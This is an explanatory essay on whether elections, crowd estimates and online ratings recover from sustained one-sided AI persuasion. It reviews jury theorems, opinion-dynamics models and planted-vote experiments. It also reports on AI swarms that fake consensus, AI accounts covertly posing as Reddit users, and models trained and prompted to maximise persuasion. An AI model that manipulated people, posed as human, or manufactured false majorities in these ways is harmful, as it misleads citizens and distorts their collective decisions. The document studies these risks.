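# Whether Collective Human Judgment Corrects Itself Against Sustained AI Persuasion

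## What it means for a population to correct itself

Elections, opinion polls, product ratings and market prices each combine many people's views into a collective judgment, a single belief or choice. Political scientists and economists have studied for decades how well collective judgments withstand deliberate attempts to change them. Conversational AI has reopened the question because one system can argue a case with a very large number of people at once, indefinitely. Suppose a province will hold a referendum in a year, and one side runs an AI system that argues only for "yes" every day until the polls close. Would that campaign change the result?

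Whether persuasion changes the result of a vote depends largely on how close the vote would otherwise have been. In October 2024, amid accusations of Russian interference, Moldovans voted on securing their country's path toward the European Union. With nearly all votes counted, AP's *Moldova narrowly votes to secure path toward EU membership* (2024) put "yes" at 50.39 percent, so the referendum would have failed if four in every thousand voters had switched from "yes" to "no". Two years later, Albertans voted on whether to stay in Canada or begin the legal process toward a binding vote on leaving. CTV News' *Albertans divided on immigration questions after rejecting separation. Live updates* (2026) put the preliminary share for staying at roughly 75 percent, so the other side would have needed to win over about another quarter of all voters.

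It is also easy to read too much into the Alberta result. Before the vote, *Alberta's Referendum, Online* (Ross, Steel and colleagues, 2026) reported roughly eight times as much online engagement for influential pro-independence accounts as for their opponents, while polls showed about two-thirds of Albertans in favour of staying. The population may have resisted a lopsided campaign, but opponents of independence campaigned too, with the premier's support, and nobody can rerun the year without the posts to see whether the 25 percent for leaving would otherwise have been 20.

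### What counts as correction

A population corrects itself when its own responses move its collective judgment back toward where it would have been without the persuasion campaign. People may forget what they were told, look things up, argue back, or bet against a price they think is wrong. Opinion may also return after a court bans the campaign, but that isn't self-correction because the court caused the change.

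A one-sided campaign is a sustained effort by one party to move opinion in its favor by presenting only its own case. The campaign may be entirely truthful. A population is informed if its members can find the relevant facts and the other side's arguments through sources the campaigner does not control, even if most of them have not looked before the campaign starts.

Such a campaign may persuade people, manipulate them, or do some of each. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, describes persuasion as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as bypassing that process by deceiving them. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, instead define manipulation as a kind of persuasion that circumvents a person's capacity to reason. They contrast it with rational persuasion,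 which relies on facts, sound reasons and open goals. They consider the process of manipulation harmful even when it doesn't change anyone's mind.

The line between persuasion and manipulation is hard to draw in practice. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), experts often ask whether the target is fully aware of the influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) objects that nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure are hard to miss, yet most people would still call them manipulative. It also raises the possibility that accurate information can manipulate through the choice of what to include. A campaign that tells only truths, all of them favourable to "yes", is therefore a borderline case. A selective truth and a lie can shift a referendum by the same amount, but they call for different responses. Opponents can show that a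 lie is false, but to answer a selective truth they have to supply the missing facts themselves.

The definition of self-correction counts a return to the original opinion even if that opinion was wrong. Suppose the referendum is about a flood barrier, most residents believe the river is safe, and the "yes" campaign hands out an accurate new flood map. Support for the barrier jumps, then slides back to where it began. By the definition, the town has corrected itself, even though it has disregarded information it needed. A return to the starting point is therefore a good sign only when the campaign's case was weaker than it looked.

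A population that never changed its mind would pass any test of resistance to persuasion, but it would also never learn anything. To distinguish good judgment from stubbornness, a researcher needs at least two persuasion campaigns, one well founded and one not. People with good judgment would follow only the well-founded campaign, while stubborn people would ignore both and gullible people would follow both. If an experiment tests only a single false message and opinions barely change, the result could reflect either good judgment or stubbornness.

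### What changes when the persuader is cheap, tireless and personal

Human campaigners have always been able to argue one side for a year. AI campaigners differ mainly in that they cost less, don't tire, and can argue with each person in private.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compares campaign methods by their cost per persuaded voter, which is the price of one contact divided by the chance that the contact changes a vote. In a hypothetical case where each contact costs $2 and one in forty changes a vote, the cost is $80 per changed vote. The paper follows the political scientist John Zaller in splitting persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. A campaign has to pay both to produce arguments and to get voters to listen to them. AI clearly lowers the first cost, but it may not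 lower the second.

A chatbot can return to the same subject every week for months at almost no cost, while a volunteer who knocks on doors is unlikely to come back that often. These repeated contacts can rebuild a persuasive effect that has begun to fade, but they can also bore people or annoy them into leaving.

Personalization means fitting a message to what the campaigner knows about the individual. A farmer hears about grain prices and a nurse hears about hospital budgets. Tailoring may make each argument more persuasive, but even if it doesn't, each person hears a case that is hidden from everyone else. A television advertisement is public, so opponents watch it and journalists check it. They have no common text to answer when the campaign takes place in a million private conversations. If it has promised the farmer and the nurse incompatible things, neither may ever find out.

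### Adding up a campaign

Whether any of this moves a collective judgment is partly a matter of arithmetic:

**net shift = (reach × effect on those reached × retention) − offset from counter-messages**

Reach is the share of the population that receives the message. The effect on those reached is the average change in their views, for instance in points on a scale from 0 (completely against) to 100 (completely in favour). Retention is the share of that change still present on the day their views matter. A counter-message is an argument or correction that opposes the campaign and reaches some of the same people.

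In a hypothetical example, a campaign reaches 10 percent of the population and moves those people by 10 points, and 40 percent of the change survives until the vote. The population's average view then shifts by 0.10 × 10 × 0.40 = 0.4 points. If opponents reach 5 percent of the population and move those people 8 points back, with the same survival rate, they offset 0.05 × 8 × 0.40 = 0.16 points, leaving a net shift of 0.24 points.

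Because the factors multiply, one small factor shrinks the total effect. A persuader who permanently moved people by 30 points but reached only one person in a thousand would shift the average by 0.03 points. Greater reach increases the shift proportionally, so the campaign that shifted the average by 0.4 points would shift it by 3.2 if it reached 80 percent of people.

The effect of a sustained campaign depends heavily on how fast persuasion fades. Suppose a campaign runs every month, and each round reaches 10 percent of the population and moves those people 10 points each, which raises the population average by 1 point. If 40 percent of the accumulated effect survives from each month to the next, the total just after each round climbs toward 1 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about 1.67 points. By a vote held a month after the last round, about 0.67 points would remain, compared with 0.4 after a single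 round. Under these assumptions, a year of campaigning leaves less than twice the effect of a single month. If 90 percent survived each month, a long enough campaign would leave about 9 points, compared with 0.9 for a single round.

The formula mainly leaves out people's influence on each other. Someone the campaign has convinced may repeat the argument to friends and relatives. If each point of change in one person produced another 0.2 points among them, and they passed on the same fraction in turn, the total shift would grow by a quarter, since 1 ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 1.25. Friends may equally talk the person out of it, making the final shift smaller than the formula gives. The size of this effect will differ between subjects people discuss constantly and those they never mention.

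Estimates of persuasion from studies may not apply to real campaigns. Researchers usually measure the effect on people who agreed to take part in a study, whereas a real campaign may mostly reach people who already agree with it and whose views can't shift much further. The number of counter-messages also varies, since a highly visible campaign tends to provoke more of them than a discreet one.

### The optimistic argument

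Recent optimists about AI persuasion have put most of their weight on attention. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that studies make persuasion unusually easy, because the participants have volunteered to listen, and that conditions in real life are far more hostile. Simon likewise thinks that getting hold of someone's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening. Together with older ideas about crowds, debate and markets, their point belongs to a longer argument:

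1. **Errors cancel.** People misjudge in different directions, so their mistakes largely offset each other when a vote or an average pools their views.
2. **Few are reached.** Most people never receive the campaign's messages, or pay them no attention.
3. **Persuaders are discounted.** People who notice that someone wants something from them give the arguments less weight.
4. **Truth has an edge.** Other things equal, an accurate case convinces more people than a false one, and corrections of false claims work.
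5. **Effects fade.** Much of the change that a message produces is gone by the time anyone votes, buys or bets.
6. **Opponents answer.** The other side reaches some of the same people and pushes them back.
7. **Someone is rewarded or organized to correct.** Traders earn money by betting against a wrong price, and platforms give volunteers the means to fix or annotate errors.

Therefore a one-sided campaign, however skilled the persuader, leaves the collective judgment of an informed population close to where it would have been.

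An optimist does not need all seven premises. If hardly anyone hears the campaign, it matters little whether its effects fade, and strong counter-messages could offset wide reach. This makes the argument stronger, because refuting one premise does not by itself show that the result would change. A single development that weakened several premises together would be a more serious threat. For example, an assistant that most voters consulted daily and had come to trust would have wide reach, and voters would discount its claims little. It could also repeat its case before the effect faded, with no opponent present in the conversation.

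Some of the premises also support less than they seem to. Mistakes cancel out when they point in different directions, but a campaign pushes the people it reaches the same way. The advantage of true claims over false ones protects a population only when the campaigner is wrong. Low reach is not self-correction in the strict sense, because a population that never received the message had nothing to correct. Not having received it would not protect the population if the campaigner found a better way to reach people.

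Even when opponents answer, they may not answer well enough. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, describe many public decisions as contests between rival persuaders, and warn that access to the most capable AI could come to decide them. If both sides have that access, their efforts may roughly cancel, but if only one does, the other side's answers may be too weak even when they arrive on time.

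### How to read the experiments

Evidence on these premises comes mostly from survey experiments and field experiments. In a survey experiment, researchers recruit participants, usually for pay, assign them to receive a message, and compare their views before and after, or with those of a control group. In a field experiment, researchers run a randomized study during ordinary use, or in a working market or platform, where people may ignore the message or never come across it.

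Survey experiments can overestimate or underestimate how much AI persuades people in practice. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, point out that these experiments measure how persuasive a chatbot is once a persuasive conversation is taking place, and such conversations may be rare in daily life. But participants talk only once, to an unfamiliar chatbot, whereas a real assistant may have information about its user and months to persuade them. To account for the gap between surveys and daily life, Chen and colleagues relied on informed guesses from academics and campaign practitioners about how much of an advertisement's effect would survive outside the survey.

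The two designs also estimate different parts of the formula. A survey experiment estimates the effect on those reached, while a field experiment commonly averages over everyone assigned to the campaign, including those who never encountered it. The field estimate therefore already includes reach, and multiplying it by reach would count reach twice.

Comparing studies requires some care, even when both use a 0 to 100 scale, because their control groups can differ. Hackenburg and colleagues measured persuasion against a control group who chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group information cards that favoured one side. A 5-point effect would be the whole effect of a persuasive conversation in the first design, but only what the conversation added to the effect of the cards in the second.

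Many studies report effects in standard deviations instead of points. A standard deviation measures how widely views are spread, and it lets researchers compare studies that used different scales. On the five-point scale that Velez and colleagues used, one standard deviation is about 1.4 points, or roughly a third of the scale's range. An effect of 0.1 standard deviations there would be between 3 and 4 points on a 0 to 100 scale. If people's views were closer together, the same 0.1 would be fewer points.

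Neither unit is a share of the vote. A voter can change sides by moving 4 points, from 48 to 52, or move 20 points, from 10 to 30, and still vote no. To convert attitudes into votes, Velez and colleagues counted support for a policy as a vote in favour and neutrality or opposition as a vote against, then compared the shares. How much a shift in attitudes changes the vote depends on how many people are near the dividing line. Some papers, including the one by Hackenburg and colleagues, call movements on the agreement scale "percentage points", which makes them easy to mistake for changes in vote share.

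Sample size also limits what experiments can detect. A simple comparison of two groups would need about 245,000 people in each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a switch of four voters in a thousand, at the usual 5 percent significance threshold. Asking people beforehand how they mean to vote reduces that number, but an experiment with a few thousand participants would still probably miss a shift large enough to reverse the Moldovan result.

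## Why averaging many opinions does not remove a shared push

The first premise of the optimistic argument is that errors cancel when a vote or an average pools people's views. This holds only if the errors are independent. When people share a push in the same direction, adding more of them to the vote does not offset it.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet studied majority votes between two options, one of which is correct. He assumed that each voter picks the correct option with the same probability, independently of the others. He showed that if this probability is above one half, larger groups are more likely to choose correctly, and very large groups are almost certain to. If it is below one half, larger groups are less likely to choose correctly.

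The larger an electorate, the more likely its majority is to choose the side the average voter leans toward. If 1,001 voters each have a 51 percent chance of being right, about 510 of them choose correctly on average, with a standard deviation of about 16. A majority needs only 501, so it is right about 74 percent of the time. With 10,001 such voters, it is right about 98 percent of the time. If a campaign lowers each voter's chance from 51 to 49 percent, the majority of 1,001 voters is right only about 26 percent of the time, and the majority of 10,001 about 2 percent.

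The theorem also requires votes to be independent, and a secret ballot doesn't guarantee that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that common causes can make votes correlated even if no voter influences another. Jurors hear the same witnesses, speak the same language and sit in the same hot room. If a witness lies, the lie misleads many jurors at once. A campaign that reaches much of the electorate is another common cause.

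The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann proved a version of the theorem that allows for this. They assume that shared evidence sometimes misleads voters but more often helps them. Larger groups still do better than smaller ones, but their accuracy levels off below certainty. As the group grows, the chance of a correct majority approaches the chance that the evidence favours the truth, plus half the chance that it favours neither side. If the evidence were helpful in 80 cases out of 100, neutral in 5 and misleading in 15, even an infinitely large electorate would be right only 82.5 percent of the time.

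A small amount of copying can decide a close vote. In one model described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, each voter copies an opinion leader's judgment with some probability. Suppose the leader is wrong, and voters who don't copy are right 51 percent of the time. If 2 percent of a very large electorate copies the leader, the correct share falls to 0.98 × 0.51, slightly under one half, and the majority is wrong. If voters who don't copy were right 60 percent of the time, about 17 percent of the electorate would have to copy the leader to make the majority wrong.

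### Whether uninformed errors cancel in public opinion

The political scientists Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro applied similar reasoning to American opinion polls. Most individuals knew little about politics and often gave different answers when asked again, but the public as a whole looked much steadier. In *Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public*, Page and Shapiro (1988) examined 1,128 policy questions asked more than once between 1935 and the late 1980s. Overall opinion moved by less than 6 percentage points on 58 percent of them. Among 173 questions repeated often enough to reveal swings back and forth, only 18 percent showed any.

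They suggest two reasons: random errors in measuring individual opinions cancel across many respondents, and people's temporary changes of mind offset one another.

A hypothetical election shows how powerful a shared push could be. Of a million voters, 900,000 know nothing about the choice and flip a coin, while 100,000 are informed and all choose the better option. The coin-flippers split almost evenly, so the informed voters decide the result, and the better option wins with about 550,000 votes. But if 56 percent of the uninformed voters choose the worse option, the better one gets only 396,000 of their votes and loses with a total of 496,000. A campaign aimed at the uninformed voters would need to shift only about 6 in every 100 of them to change the result.

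We can't tell from steady polls whether such a lean exists. If the public overstated some danger by the same amount every year, the polls would be just as stable as if it had been right. Page and Shapiro were aware of this problem. They thought the public could judge sensibly when it had unbiased information, but worried that officials and the media often supplied biased information. In their data, televised statements by experts and commentators were associated with very large changes in opinion. They also noted that heavy publicity in the late 1970s and early 1980s failed to turn Americans against social welfare programs and arms control.

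Critics of the cancellation argument have looked directly for errors that lean in the same direction. The economist Bryan Caplan cites a survey of Americans in Cato Unbound's *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2006). In it, 41 percent named foreign aid as one of the two largest areas of the federal budget, while only 14 percent named Social Security. Foreign aid was around 1 percent of the budget. Nobody can underestimate 1 percent by much, so underestimates could do little to offset the overestimates.

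Caplan also compares the public with economists on whether "too many immigrants" was a reason the economy was not doing better. In the public, 47 percent called it a major reason, while 80 percent of economists said it was not a reason at all. This comparison is weaker evidence than the budget question because it treats economists' opinions as the right answer. The gap mostly remained after Caplan adjusted for income, job security and ideology, but economists could still share errors of their own.

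Bartels argues in *The Irrational Electorate* that voters' errors don't cancel when millions of them misread the same fact or respond to the same vivid advertisement. To measure the consequences, Bartels compared well-informed and poorly informed voters with similar characteristics in the six presidential elections from 1972 to 1992, and estimated how everyone would have voted with full information. The popular vote differed from this estimate by three percentage points on average. *Uninformed votes* (1996), the study behind these figures, estimates that incumbent presidents did almost five points better than they would have with a fully informed electorate, and Democratic candidates almost two points better.

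Bartels found that individual voters' choices fell about halfway between fully informed choices and coin flips, yet the total differed by only three points, so most of the individual error seems to have cancelled out. The three-point estimate also assumes that uninformed voters, given the facts, would vote like well-informed people with similar survey characteristics. People who follow politics closely may differ from their neighbours in ways that surveys miss.

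The political direction of the lean varies by issue. Althaus (1998), in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, ran a similar simulation on policy questions from the 1988 and 1992 American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. On some issues the public appeared more progressive than it would have been with equal knowledge, and on others more conservative. Part of the distortion came from differences in knowledge between social groups, which skewed whose interests the polls reflected.

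Caplan (2008), in *Majorities Against Utility*, concedes that a mildly biased electorate can still make the right choice between two options. If peace is clearly better than war, a slightly hawkish electorate will still choose peace. A three-point error would not have changed the result of Alberta's vote on separation, but a small fraction of that error would have defeated Moldova's referendum.

### The error of a crowd average

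For numerical judgments, such as an average estimate or a product rating, we can write down exactly which errors averaging removes. Let *N* people estimate some quantity. Their errors have a common bias *b*, plus individual deviations that average zero and have a standard deviation of *σ*. Let *ρ* be the correlation between any two people's deviations. The expected squared error of the crowd's average is then:

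**b² + σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]**

The bias contributes *b*² to the expected squared error because averaging a constant leaves it unchanged. The rest of the error is the variance of the average, which is the sum of *N* variances and *N*(*N* − 1) covariances, divided by *N*². This gives [*N*σ² + *N*(*N* − 1)*ρ*σ²]/*N*², which simplifies to *ρ*σ² + (1 − *ρ*)σ²/*N*. As *N* grows, only the part divided by *N* disappears, leaving *b*² + *ρ*σ².

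The table gives the typical error (the square root of the formula) for hypothetical crowds judging something on a 0-to-100 scale, assuming individual deviations have a standard deviation of 20 points.

| People in the crowd | No bias, independent | Bias of 4, independent | Bias of 4, correlation of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 20.4 | 20.4 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 6.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
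| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 4.0 | 6.0 |

Going from a hundred people to a million makes the unbiased, independent crowd a hundred times more accurate but barely improves the biased one. Even a small correlation between people's errors also limits accuracy. At a correlation of 0.05, the random part of the crowd's error never falls below that of 20 independent people, however many join.

A one-sided campaign adds its net shift to *b*, and a shift of 4 points stays the same size however many people are averaged. Using the median instead of the average would help against a few extreme answers, such as planted ratings of 100, but if the campaign moved everybody by 4 points, the median would move by 4 as well.

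Averaging also preserves a helpful push. If people underestimate a risk by 4 points, an accurate campaign that raises their estimates by 4 points eliminates the bias.

If large numbers alone can't undo a shared push, people have to respond to it, perhaps by comparing their views with other people's.

### When people see each other's answers

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether seeing others' answers makes a crowd more accurate. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, Jan Lorenz, Heiko Rauhut and colleagues (2011) paid 144 students in Zurich to estimate facts about geography and crime. The students answered each question five times, and between rounds they saw either none of the others' answers, the group's average, or every individual answer. When students saw others' answers, their estimates moved closer together, but the collective estimate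 did not reliably improve. The students also grew more confident, so the group seemed to have found the right answer when its members had mostly just moved toward one another's estimates.

Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola (2017), in *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, got a more hopeful result with 1,360 participants, who could revise their estimates after seeing those of their contacts in an online network. In decentralized networks, where everyone had the same number of contacts, the group's average became more accurate. In centralized networks, where one person was connected to everybody else, the average moved toward that person's estimate, which could make it more or less accurate.

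The decentralized groups improved because people whose first guesses were far off tended to revise them more than people who had been nearly right. Suppose the true answer is 100, one person guesses 100 and another guesses 160, for an average of 130. If the accurate person moves a tenth of the way toward the other, to 106, and the inaccurate person moves halfway, to 130, the average falls to 118. If both had moved by the same proportion, the average would have stayed at 130.

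Both studies found that people's answers converge, and with only 144 participants the Zurich study could easily have missed a modest improvement in accuracy. The larger study is good evidence that conversation can correct a crowd, at least on factual questions where people have some sense of how much they know. But the correction depends on stubborn people being right more often than flexible ones. An account that never revises its answer because an operator chose it looks just like someone who is sure of the facts. Enough of these accounts would reverse the mechanism, so that well-informed people did most of the revising.

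### People who influence others but rarely listen

*Spread of Misinformation in Social Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and ParandehGheibi, 2009) models how stubborn participants affect a network. Each person starts with a numerical belief, and the average of all the starting beliefs is the truth. People meet in pairs, and when two ordinary people meet, both adopt the average of their beliefs. "Forceful" agents, who might be media outlets or political leaders, can pull another person's belief toward their own without changing theirs.

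The model assumes that even forceful agents listen occasionally. Everyone then ends up with the same belief, which is a weighted average of the starting beliefs. The weights are generally unequal, and forceful agents tend to have more than an equal share.

In a simplified version, everyone meets everyone else equally often, and ordinary people move halfway toward the belief of whomever they meet. A forceful agent does so in only one meeting out of ten, so its starting belief counts, on average, as much as ten ordinary people's. In a society of 1,000 where one forceful agent begins at 100 and the others begin at an average of 50, the expected consensus is about 50.5. With 100 forceful agents instead of one, it is about 76, because they are a tenth of the population but have slightly more than half of the total weight.

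In the full model, the damage also depends on who talks to whom. If the network is well connected, forceful agents hear from the whole society before they have spread their views very far, and this moderates them. Acemoglu and colleagues show that in some highly connected networks the distortion disappears as the society grows, provided the number of forceful agents stays fixed and none of them reaches a large part of it. The distortion is larger in a society divided into clusters with few links between them, because a forceful agent there mostly hears its own opinion repeated by people it has already influenced.

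Cheap AI accounts could break each of these conditions. Their number can grow with the society, and an account instructed to defend a position may never listen to anyone else. If a single agent in the model never listened, and everyone else listened to it directly or through others, the whole society would eventually adopt its belief. That could happen long after the election, though, and real people don't simply average opinions. They also remember why they believed something and look things up.

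Some models anchor each person to a fixed inner opinion. In the one used in *Opinion Dynamics with Multiple Adversaries* (Jalan and Papachristou, 2026), people express a mixture of that opinion and the opinions of their contacts. If manipulators stop misrepresenting themselves, everyone else's expressed opinions return to where they would have been without the manipulation. This correction is complete only because the model assumes that nobody's inner opinion has changed. Whether a campaign has a lasting effect therefore depends on whether it changes what people believe or only what they are willing to say among their friends.

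Jalan and Papachristou simulated manipulators on networks built from real links between Twitter users, Reddit users and political blogs. The manipulators could have conflicting goals, and each reported a false inner opinion to draw others' opinions closer to its own. In the simulations, polarization and disagreement often rose substantially, but in some cases adding more manipulators reduced disagreement because they counterbalanced each other.

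Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Opinion Manipulation in Multiplex Networks*, model a group in which everyone exaggerates to pull the consensus toward their own view, but incurs a penalty for saying something they don't believe. Each person's power to distort the consensus depends on the square of their influence on each platform, divided by the penalty for lying there. They find that if powerful people hold typical opinions on average, the exaggerations cancel out and the consensus is the same as if everyone had been honest. The consensus shifts when the people with the most power lean to one side.

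All the accounts in a one-sided campaign hold the same position. The cost in the model stands for things like damage to one's reputation and the discomfort of insincerity, and these accounts face little of it, since an invented person has no reputation to lose.

### Planted rankings and votes

Experiments in which researchers plant a false signal and watch how real people respond are better evidence of self-correction than any model. In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts built an online music market where 12,207 participants could listen to songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. The site showed how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. After the market had run for a while, the researchers inverted the rankings in copies of it, so that the most popular song appeared with the download count of the least popular, the second most popular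 with that of the second least popular, and so on.

For most songs, the false popularity became real, as participants downloaded songs that appeared popular and neglected those that didn't. The very best songs regained their popularity over time, so the false ranking did not fully replace the old one. But popularity in the inverted markets matched the songs' appeal less closely, and participants downloaded fewer songs overall.

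In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor ran a field experiment on a news website where users vote comments up or down. They gave some of 101,281 comments a single false vote when they were posted. A false upvote made the next viewer 32 percent more likely to upvote the comment and raised its final score by 25 percent on average. False downvotes drew some further downvotes, but they also drew upvotes from users who seemed to want to correct them. As a result, these comments' final scores did not differ significantly from those of untouched comments.

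The same users corrected unfair criticism but went along with unearned praise, perhaps because people notice an injustice to a commenter more readily than a favour. A campaigner could exploit this difference by praising its own side instead of attacking the other. The false upvotes had a clear effect on comments about politics, business, and culture and society, but no detectable effect in several other categories, including economics and general news. A comment's score measures only approval, so the experiment doesn't show that readers of inflated comments changed their political views.

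In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (2019), Arnout van de Rijt argues that such distortions usually disappear if people have enough time. Van de Rijt reanalysed earlier experiments in which participants saw popularity figures that heavily favoured an inferior option, and found that the better option gained ground in every one. In a new, longer experiment with more choices per trial, the better option eventually dominated every time. On this account, the false ranking in the music market lasted partly because the experiment ended before the ranking could correct itself.

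This is the best experimental support for the optimists on this point. Popularity influences people's choices but doesn't fully determine them, so every new choice contains a little independent judgment, and these judgments accumulate. However, the researchers planted their false signal only once, while a sustained campaign would keep adding to it.

Suppose people choose between options A and B, and 60 percent would choose A on their own judgment. Half of them follow that judgment. The other half copy earlier votes, choosing A with a probability equal to its displayed share. Even if the displayed share starts at 10 percent, it eventually rises to 60 percent, because copying adds no bias of its own. But if planted accounts cast a fifth of all votes, always for B, the share settles at 40 percent for A, and the real voters split evenly between the options. The real voters' own judgment still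 pulls the share toward 60 percent, but the planted votes keep pushing it down. When the planted votes stop, the share slowly returns to 60 percent.

People who leave ratings or vote on comments also have little reason to correct an error beyond a sense of fairness, whereas traders can profit from correcting a false price.

### AI-run planted accounts

Planted accounts were not very effective when people had to run them. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) use the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign as their baseline. One percent of users saw 70 percent of its content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. The campaign may have had other aims, such as spreading distrust, but it seems to have failed to change public opinion mostly because it reached too few people.

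Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI could remove some of the limits on human operators. They define a malicious AI swarm as a group of AI-controlled agents that keep the same identities over time, coordinate toward a shared goal, adapt to people's reactions, need little supervision and can work across platforms. Older automated accounts were easier to detect because they mostly repeated the same messages. Members of a swarm could instead disagree about details and sound like different people.

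The main concern is manufactured consensus. People treat other people's opinions as evidence, and the value of that evidence depends on the opinions being independent. Suppose a reader with no prior opinion sees 26 comments on a proposal, 15 for and 11 against, and believes each commenter independently has a 60 percent chance of being right. The four extra comments in favour imply odds of about five to one that the proposal is good. But if one operator wrote eight of the favourable comments, only seven of the 18 real commenters were in favour, and the same reasoning gives odds of about five to one against. The reader reasoned sensibly but reached the opposite conclusion from the one the real commenters supported.

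The same thing can happen without planted accounts when many people pass on one chatbot's answers as their own, but a swarm also hides how many sources there are. A reader who knew that eight comments came from a single campaign could ignore them.

Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as conditional and describe some responses that could limit them. People may become more sceptical of unverified posts, move to smaller communities or rely more on established news outlets. These responses would protect people from fake consensus but could also make them less willing to listen to real strangers.

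A later simulation, *Mass Manipulation in Simulated Social Networks* (Kainz, Sulik and colleagues, 2026), models 50 agents who discuss each other's honesty and try to work out whom to trust. One agent always lies and tries to convince the rest that it is honest. When agents mostly discussed familiar subjects, a well-placed liar succeeded, and opinions became volatile and polarized. Encouragingly, when agents chose subjects at random, the liar's influence collapsed in every kind of network tested, and opinions came to match reality fairly well.

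The liar had gained its influence by becoming the topic everyone discussed, and choosing topics at random took that advantage away. It isn't obvious that random topics would work against a swarm. The simulation had a single manipulator that wanted a good reputation for itself, while a swarm could spread its case over many accounts and subjects. The liar also occasionally gave itself away through a sign that other agents could always trust, and written text has few such signs. The researchers leave open whether people would vary their attention this way.

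Observed campaigns are still less sophisticated than the ones this argument describes. In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) report no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. They distinguish swarms from campaigns that use AI only to write content and from centrally managed networks of invented people. They expect people and AI systems to run campaigns together before any swarm works alone. They also cite research on a state-backed campaign that published more articles after it began to use AI, with no loss of credibility detected in a survey experiment. These findings show that a campaign can produce more without becoming less believable, but not that it convinced anyone.

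Tianqi Song, Yugin Tan and colleagues (2025) tested part of this argument in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, where people discussed social issues with either one AI agent or several. The researchers kept the content of the conversation the same and varied only how many agents it was split among. Participants who faced several agents felt more pressure to agree and moved further toward the agents' position. In a real discussion, other people might have broken the apparent unanimity.

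From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts that posed as ordinary users on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite challenges to their opinions and mark the comments that change their minds. The researchers reported in a draft paper that the AI comments earned this mark three to six times as often as human ones. The forum's members had not agreed to take part, and its moderators protested when they found out. The experiment tested how well individual accounts persuaded people who had asked for an argument, so it provides little evidence about whether a crowd of such accounts could create a false majority.

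A false majority could affect decisions even if it persuaded few people. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues point out that only an estimated 36 percent of people in Africa used the internet in 2025, but that they included many of the journalists, officials and politicians who set the terms of national debate. If these people judge public opinion by social media, they may mistake a planted consensus for the country's view and act on it. Good polling offers some protection because pollsters choose whom to ask. Alberta's polls showed a majority for staying despite the lopsided engagement online.

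## How persuasive AI is in conversation, and what personalization adds

If AI can change people's minds by arguing with them one at a time, a campaign that uses it doesn't need to fake a crowd. In paid experiments, a single conversation with a persuasive chatbot usually moves people's views by between 2 and 13 points on a 0 to 100 scale, and giving the chatbot personal details in advance adds little. These figures estimate the immediate effect on people who had the conversation, and much of that effect fades over the following months.

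### How far one conversation moves people

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments. In them, 76,977 UK adults each talked with one of 19 AI models, which argued for an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Across conditions, the average conversation moved people about 9 points toward the model's position, compared with a control group.

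Larger models persuaded people more, but training and instructions could matter more than size. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with a gain of 1.6 points. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people by 8.6 and 11.8 points, a gap of 3.2 points. They differed mainly in their post-training, which is the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned from a huge body of text.

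Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models specifically to persuade. They used 56,283 conversations to teach a second model to predict how far a reply would shift a person's opinion. The persuading model then wrote at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and the second model picked the one it predicted would work best. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the earlier, much larger version of GPT-4o. A campaign could therefore build a strong persuader without access to the most advanced systems. This kind of training increased persuasiveness by up to 51 percent, but models that commercial developers had already trained heavily gained only about 0.6 points on average.

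Instructions also affected persuasiveness. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, 27 percent more than the 8.3 points from telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques that human campaigners favour did worse than the instruction to be as persuasive as possible, including moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values.

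Opinions about well-known politicians moved less. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes experiments by Hause Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot supporting either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points on a 0 to 100 scale. According to 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris, while the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward Trump. Before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, similar conversations shifted people by up to 10 points.

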